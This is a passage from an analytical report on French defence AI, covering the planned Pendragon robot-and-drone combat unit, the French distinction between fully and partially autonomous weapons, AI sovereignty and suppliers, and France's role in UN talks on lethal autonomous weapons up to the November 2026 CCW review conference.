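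France's planned combat robot unit would have 10 to 15 ground robots and about 60 drones, according to *France to establish its first combat robot unit by summer 2027*, in which the Turkish think tank ANKASAM relays reporting from the French magazine *Le Point*. Some robots would carry ammunition and supplies, and others machine guns or heat-seeking missiles. The drones would scout and strike. A small group of soldiers would coordinate the robots and drones through an AI system called C2 Pendragon.

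The Pendragon unit does not exist yet. The army tested Hermione, a hydrogen-powered ground vehicle, at its Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan base in January 2026, according to Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV to build its first AI-led*. The ministry's programme for a press visit to Bruz on 19 June included the pursuit of a drone, acoustic detection, and automated identification and firing inside a netted flight enclosure. Boursorama's *Programme Pendragon* (2026) reported that soldiers were working with robots in July at Guer, in Brittany, where an army representative called Pendragon "the next move" and not a copy of what Ukraine does. According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, Pendragon appears in the capability table of the updated military programming law, so it is more than a laboratory project.

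Whether Pendragon is a SALIA depends on who decides to fire, and the public descriptions point in different directions. The ministry speaks of an autonomous unit. But the officer in charge of its tactical side said that about 15 soldiers in the rear would remotely control and coordinate the machines, in place of 120 to 130 soldiers at risk. This comes from the Russian radio station Говорит Москва's *Le Point*, again relaying the magazine, so the exact wording may have suffered. Suppose that the unit has to hold a crossroads:

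| What happens | Category |
|---|---|
| A robot shows an armoured vehicle to a soldier, who aims and fires the robot's gun | Remotely operated |
| The software identifies the vehicle and proposes a shot, and a soldier approves it | Decision support |
| An officer assesses the area and allows fire on armoured vehicles within 1 km for one hour. The machines choose the targets and fire, and safeguards hold them to those limits | SALIA |
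| The machines lose contact, rewrite their limits and pursue vehicles into the next village, with no assessment by command | SALA |

Fifteen soldiers for 75 machines means five machines each, and more when some soldiers are resting or commanding. They could hardly steer them all by hand in a fight, though they might approve individual shots if these were rare. Jamming makes even that doubtful. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that command can either validate the decision to fire or, where jamming cuts the link, give the machine clear conditions for firing in advance. An order that sets such conditions closely fits the SALIA definition, provided that it has limits and the safeguards work. Pendragon will therefore most likely be able to operate as a SALIA, even if soldiers approve most shots in its first years.

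Nothing public suggests that Pendragon can rewrite its rules and leave its framework, so there is no good reason to call it a SALA. However, the public descriptions do not answer several questions on which its classification and safety depend:

- whether a person must approve each shot, and whether the machines may select people as targets or only vehicles and drones;
- what area and time limits apply, and who can change them during a mission;
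- what an armed robot does when it loses its link;
- whether one machine can redirect another, which the committee's guideline G8 restricts;
- how often the software misidentified targets in trials, and what the legal reviewers concluded.

The ministry has good reason to keep some of this secret, because an enemy who knew what the robots do without a communications link could exploit it. But disclosing whether people are permitted targets, or whether the legal review is finished, would not help an enemy much.

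Rondepierre told deputies that he could produce concrete evidence of the ethical work behind any system they asked about. He also said that AMIAD did not develop "killer robots", but had to study what adversaries might do with them. Seventeen months later, the agency was preparing to show automated firing to journalists. This is consistent with his statement under the French definitions, though many people outside the ministry would find the distinction between automated firing and "killer robots" less obvious.

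Rondepierre was less convincing when he said that engineers know very precisely the effects of the systems they build. The ministry's own task force had been more cautious about neural networks in 2019. Catherine Hervieu, a deputy in the Socialist group, raised the Israeli army's hasty approval of strikes. Rondepierre accepted that people cannot keep up if the time between observing and acting falls towards zero, but said that this was a choice for those who design and use the tools. That is true of any one system, but commanders still face pressure to choose speed.

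### What sovereignty means and how far France has it

Rondepierre defines AI sovereignty as mastering the technologies by having people who also know how to develop them. He thinks France can't realistically produce everything, but should be able to do the work itself if it loses access to a foreign product. The ministry's definition also includes control of data storage, models and computing power. Rondepierre wants the state itself to have the capability for the most sensitive uses, with nuclear deterrence as the extreme case.

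This definition is sensible, because full self-sufficiency would cost far more than France is spending. It is also convenient for officials, who can call a dependence acceptable as long as some French engineers understand the product. It helps to consider, layer by layer, what would happen if a supplier withdrew.

| Layer | Current position | If the supplier withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Nvidia has a near-monopoly, and France buys through partners | Existing machines would run, but replacing them would be very hard |
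| Supercomputer | Asgard, from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange | The ministry would keep the machine but might struggle with repairs and upgrades |
| Language models | Mistral and open-source models | AMIAD could continue with models it holds and has the right and skill to modify |
| Data and expertise | The ministry's own data and AMIAD's staff | Little direct effect, as long as the experts stay |

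Mistral is the strongest part of the ministry's case. AMIAD first signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and in December 2025 the ministry formally notified it of a framework agreement, which lets the ministry place successive orders on agreed terms. Rondepierre argued that Mistral has French roots and internationally recognised skills, while the ministry can offer it unusual problems such as satellite and hyperspectral imagery. He did not want to turn it into a defence company, which would distract it from its main business. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's technical deputy director, lists uses that include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon.

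By Rondepierre's own test, a French supplier is not enough, because the ministry must also be able to keep, inspect and retrain the models if Mistral fails, changes owner or loses interest. Asgard and AMIAD's staff make this possible in principle. The agency also audits outside products to check that they are secure and behave as intended. But using Mistral does not reduce the dependence on Nvidia, and Rondepierre said that the supply of processors was a matter for the finance ministry and the president's office. *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française*, published in June 2026 by the French engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, makes the broader criticism that dependence on American technology is a central issue for the forces' freedom of action.

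Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, designated defence AI an essential security interest of France when she opened AMIAD's new building at Bruz in June 2026, according to a ministry text in AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle l’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*. The wording resembles Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a member state depart from EU rules to protect essential security interests connected with arms production. If the ministry intends to use that article, it will find it easier to give contracts to French companies without opening them to the rest of Europe. It would still have to justify each exception, and the designation would not provide a French-made processor.

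A national command system is also harder to fund with European money. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported on 14 October that Arcadia had failed to win EU funding because, for the time being, it looked too typically French. A national system gives France more control, but other countries have little reason to pay for it unless their own companies and armies benefit. France may succeed later with more partners, but it would have to share decisions about the design.

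France plans to open the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence in Rennes in summer 2027. Vautrin's ministry announced it on 12 November 2026. The centre will work on common methods for evaluating and deploying AI services, so that allies can rely on one another's systems. It will not build the services itself, which remains AMIAD's job for the French forces. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) gives a minimum staff of 34, half of them French. Six allies had shown interest but none had formally committed, and France hoped to settle their commitments at a meeting in March 2027.

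France first planned it as a NATO centre of excellence, but the alliance has frozen the creation of new ones, so France is going ahead without accreditation and will seek it later. The plan is modest and rather promising. Shared tests could give France influence over allied practice that its budget could not buy, and foreign experts might examine French systems more closely than AMIAD's own evaluators do.

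The most serious objection to the effort is its scale. Several deputies asked in 2025 how France could keep up with American and Chinese spending. Rondepierre said that his resources were sufficient for his mission, but that more machines would let his teams improve models faster. He has also said that France is very clearly ahead in Europe, just after remarking that countries reveal too little for solid comparisons. The Sénat was less confident in a 2026 report on drones and military AI, which described French anti-drone capabilities as still *échantillonnaires*, meaning that the forces have samples rather than useful quantities. AMIAD can improve the software of these weapons, but the DGA and the manufacturers have to supply them in quantity.

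## France's position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2021 France has tried to write its distinction between fully autonomous weapons (SALA) and partially autonomous ones (SALIA) into international law. The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any state can block a decision. France first asked for a political declaration and now asks for a binding protocol. In November 2026 the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be legally binding.

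### How the CCW decides

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, according to Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026). Its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, each covering one category, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Each state chooses which protocols to accept. The latest, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. Magnus Løvold follows the talks for a newsletter published by Lex International and favours a treaty on AI weapons.

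The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. Between these meetings, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). This UN term can cover more than the French term SALA. Diplomats, officers and lawyers attend, as do the Red Cross and campaign groups. The GGE cannot adopt a treaty. Its task for 2024 to 2026 was to draft elements of an instrument without deciding what kind it would be, and its chair kept the draft in an evolving document called the rolling text.

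Both the GGE and the parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if one state objects. A state that dislikes a protocol can decline to join it, but by withholding consensus it also prevents the others from adopting it within the CCW. A single state can block procedural decisions too. Before the 2026 conference, diplomats expected Russia to object to letting the European Union speak, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. On the first day of the conference, Russia blocked the agenda.

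### From a declaration to a protocol

France helped start the talks. A French ambassador chaired the 2013 meeting at which the parties agreed to discuss LAWS, and France launched the first expert meeting in 2014. Germany chaired the next two, and the 2016 review conference created the GGE.

France did not want a treaty at first. In 2017 it joined Germany in proposing a political declaration that humans should keep control over lethal force, followed by a code of conduct and a committee of technical experts. A declaration might have attracted states that would refuse a treaty, but it would not have bound them. Parly's task force still rejected a ban in 2019.

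That year the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that IHL applies fully to LAWS, that humans remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should review new weapons, assess risks and guard against theft or hacking. They also describe the CCW as the right forum for discussing LAWS. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much human control is enough.

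France tried to build on the guiding principles in *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), a paper based partly on the Defence Ethics Committee's opinion of five months earlier. France asked states to commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous weapons, which it said would contradict the principles on international humanitarian law, human responsibility, human-machine interaction and accountability. For partially autonomous weapons, it proposed national measures, each linked to one or two principles. One of these links is weak, because France cited principle (j), which protects progress in peaceful uses of the technology, to argue against hampering progress "including in the military field".

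The two-tier approach would prohibit one class of autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It has diplomatic appeal because states that want a ban get one, and military powers keep most of what they are building. France was among the 70 states behind the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), and it worked on the two tiers in smaller European groups. By 2024 it supported an additional protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A binding ban that covers only weapons France has already refused would constrain it little, which helps explain why it changed its mind about a treaty.

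### What France would prohibit and what it would regulate

The fullest statement of the position is France's *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General. Its annex, which France wrote with Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway, would prohibit LAWS that:

- are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot distinguish civilians and soldiers out of action from enemy combatants;
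- have effects that nobody can limit, anticipate and control as IHL requires;
- cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
- operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command".

IHL already prohibits the first three, as the annex implies by describing weapons that cannot comply with IHL as "de facto prohibited". Restating existing law in a protocol is still useful because it makes it harder for a government to claim that the law does not apply to a new technology. But only the fourth prohibition adds a new category, the SALA.

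The annex's wording differs slightly from the ethics committee's. For the committee, a system is a SALA only if it can go beyond its framework of use, while the annex covers systems that can set their own objectives or modify, without human validation, "their initial programme or their mission framework". Read literally, the annex includes a weapon that retrains itself in combat but never leaves its assigned area, which the committee would accept as a SALIA. French diplomats could answer that such a weapon does not operate "completely" outside human control, but a treaty would need to settle whether it is covered.

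All other LAWS would be legal but regulated. States would assess whether they can use a system lawfully, test its reliability, train its operators, and limit the types of target it attacks and where, for how long and on what scale it operates. Humans would define the mission and approve any substantial change to it. France also wants humans to take "critical decisions over the use of force", but it doesn't specify whether approving a mission in advance counts as one. If advance approval counts, a machine may choose and fire at each target within that mission.

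Each state would carry out these measures itself. In its *Working Paper* (2024) for the CCW meeting that November, France wrote that the challenges posed by these other systems "do not call for a ban". The proposed protocol would encourage states to exchange good practice voluntarily and to consult one another. The main elements in the annex to the Secretary-General's submission do not include inspections. France's proposed committee of technical experts would report on new technology but not on compliance.

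France argued for holding the talks in the CCW because the convention balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns, allows new protocols, and brings together technical, military and legal experts. France's main argument in the November paper was that only the CCW could produce rules that the states likely to develop LAWS would accept and therefore apply. The General Assembly can adopt a text by majority vote, but it can't make the major military powers comply.

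### A ship's gun under two definitions

Under the working definition in the GGE's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a LAWS is a combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It is still a LAWS even if a person has set the parameters of the target.

Suppose a frigate carries a gun to shoot down missiles. An officer studies the radar picture, finds no friendly aircraft nearby, and allows the gun to engage fast incoming objects within 2 km for the next half hour. The software then classifies each object and fires by itself.

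| Question | French categories | Rolling text |
|---|---|---|
| Does the officer's framework change the classification? | Yes, it makes the gun a SALIA | No, the gun is still a LAWS |
| May the navy use the gun? | Yes, under conditions | Yes, if it can comply with IHL and humans keep appropriate judgement and control |
| What if the gun could extend its own mission? | It could become a SALA, which France refuses | States "should" prevent significant changes without human intervention |

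Vie publique's *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026) notes that a 2020 French parliamentary report did not class missile interception systems as fully autonomous, because humans supervise them. France could also argue that an older gun is merely automated, a class that its annex excludes from the protocol. The rolling text allows for exclusions but does not list any.

A ban on all LAWS, as the GGE defines them, would cover the frigate's gun, but a ban on SALA would affect no known French weapon. The rolling text prohibits only LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL, and those whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It mentions the defining feature of a SALA, the ability to change its own mission, only among the measures of human control. To have SALA banned under this text, France would have to argue,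 as it did in 2021, that they can never comply with IHL, or get a separate prohibition added.

France has accepted a wide definition of LAWS since at least its 2024 annex, so it does not disagree with the GGE on that point. It disagrees more with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) about where the ban should begin. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed prohibiting LAWS that target people, because the organisation finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also proposed that LAWS target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The status of other objects can change quickly, since a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying families by the afternoon.

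The frigate's gun passes both of the ICRC's tests. A ground robot that an officer allows to select enemy soldiers for an hour fails the first, though French doctrine could treat it as a lawful SALIA. The ICRC's ban would therefore limit France's own options, which is a good reason to think it would restrain states more than the ban France proposes.

### The 2025 joint paper, the votes and the Paris declaration

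In November 2025 France was one of 42 parties that backed a *Working paper* (2025) submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland. The parties described the rolling text as a work in progress but a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and said they were ready to negotiate within the CCW. France was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

The paper differs clearly from France's 2017 preference for a declaration, but much less from its 2024 position, when France already wanted a two-tier protocol under the CCW. France made concessions on the details. It accepted "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a key principle, although it refers to sufficient human control in its own papers. Judging by the version dated a month later, it also accepted a starting draft without an express ban on fully autonomous weapons, though it could still ask for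 such a ban in the negotiations.

Meanwhile the General Assembly took up LAWS every year. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted as follows:

| Year | For–against–abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | Completion of the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
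| 2026 | 163–5–9 | An advance to negotiations in the CCW |

The 2024 consultations were meant to speed up the slow work in Geneva, according to Klare in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The full Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and the 2025 resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. France voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and was not among the opponents in 2025. The five states that voted no in October 2026 were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. France's support for negotiations makes a vote in favour far more likely than an abstention.

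The later resolutions were easy for France to support because they sent the subject back to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records the 2025 vote. The campaign, a coalition of groups that want a treaty, was disappointed with the resolution's text.

France also sought support outside the UN. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it promoted a declaration on human control. 28 countries had backed the declaration by the time France described it in *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, its submission to the Secretary-General on military AI. The signatories pledged not to let autonomous weapons make life-or-death decisions while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The pledge is voluntary and as narrow in scope as Parly's in 2019. Its value depends on whether states tempted by such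 weapons sign it, which can't be judged from the number of signatories alone.

The submission covers much more than weapons. France proposed the First Committee as a possible home for talks on military AI in general, provided that they worked by consensus and did not start before the GGE's mandate ended in 2026. So France objects to majority rule among states that will never build the systems, and to a second forum that duplicates the first, but not to holding talks in New York. In the submission, France also repeated, almost word for word, the ethics committee's disputed recommendation on adjustable automation.

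France co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on military AI, which the First Committee adopted by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. But according to the United Nations, it was one of nine states that voted against another resolution, on the risks of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. France had already promised in 2022, with Britain and the United States, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so its vote probably reflects a dislike of Assembly resolutions on deterrence more than any wish to automate a launch.

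### The GGE report and the 2026 review conference

The UN Group of Governmental Experts had a detailed draft report by July 2026. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) judged it a strong enough basis for negotiations, although the draft no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC urged states to keep the definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems, the human control measures and the reliability tests.

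On 5 September the parties agreed on a report. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the report. Løvold considers it heavily watered down. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama still proposed that states use its elements to negotiate a protocol within a year. France did not co-sponsor the proposal.

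The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold traces how the proposed mandate shrank:

| Date | Proposal |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of two years |
| 19 November, evening | The main terms in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
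| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| 21 November, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 21 November, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had supported the October version earlier in the week. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised agreement to any negotiations.

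The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters less than the headlines suggest, because a mandate to "elaborate" has led to a treaty before. In 2019, at Russia's own initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. The removal of "protocol" matters more, because the parties will now have to agree again on whether the result is binding, and any of them can refuse. The mandate also no longer mentions "prohibitions and restrictions", the two tiers that France had spent five years promoting. France can propose them again in the talks, but the mandate does not oblige anyone to discuss them.

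According to Løvold's account of the bargaining, Russia and the United States weakened the text. The account does not mention France. France was nominally part of the pro-treaty majority, having asked for a protocol in 2024 and for negotiations in 2025. That majority made the concessions that led to the final wording, hoping to keep Russia and the United States involved. French policy has the same stated aim.

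### Whether to leave the CCW

Campaigners had prepared for this result. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) argued that the Assembly's record vote was a reason to open treaty negotiations. Just before the conference, the organisation's *Un traité mondial est nécessaire pour combattre la menace des armes autonomes* (2026) warned that failure would leave civilians exposed to fast-moving military technology. Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject any mandate for less than a protocol. After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to turn to another forum.

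The case for leaving the CCW is that two states opposed to binding rules can now block any move towards them there, and that governments have got around such deadlocks before. The CCW adopted its last protocol over twenty years ago. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions gave up on it and wrote their own treaties, in 1997 and 2008. The Arms Trade Treaty is an even closer parallel, because the General Assembly adopted it by vote in 2013 after three states had blocked consensus. France joined all three treaties.

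France's reply, as of 2024, was that rules on LAWS would not govern these weapons unless the states that build them took part. This is a serious point, because a treaty that Russia and the United States ignored would bind mainly countries that already intend to be careful, and might leave French forces facing weapons they had given up. But the argument depends on those states eventually accepting rules in the CCW, which the conference gave little reason to expect. A treaty outside the CCW could still affect arms exports, joint operations and what companies are willing to build, even if the largest powers stayed out.

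The CCW also protects France from rules it does not want, because France can withhold its consent. In another forum, a majority might adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on LAWS that target people, and France would have to accept it or stay out. French papers do not give this as a reason for preferring the CCW, but the armed forces have probably considered it. As a sensible compromise, France could give the new talks a fixed period, perhaps until the original target of 2028, and then support negotiations elsewhere if Russia or the United States still refused a binding protocol.
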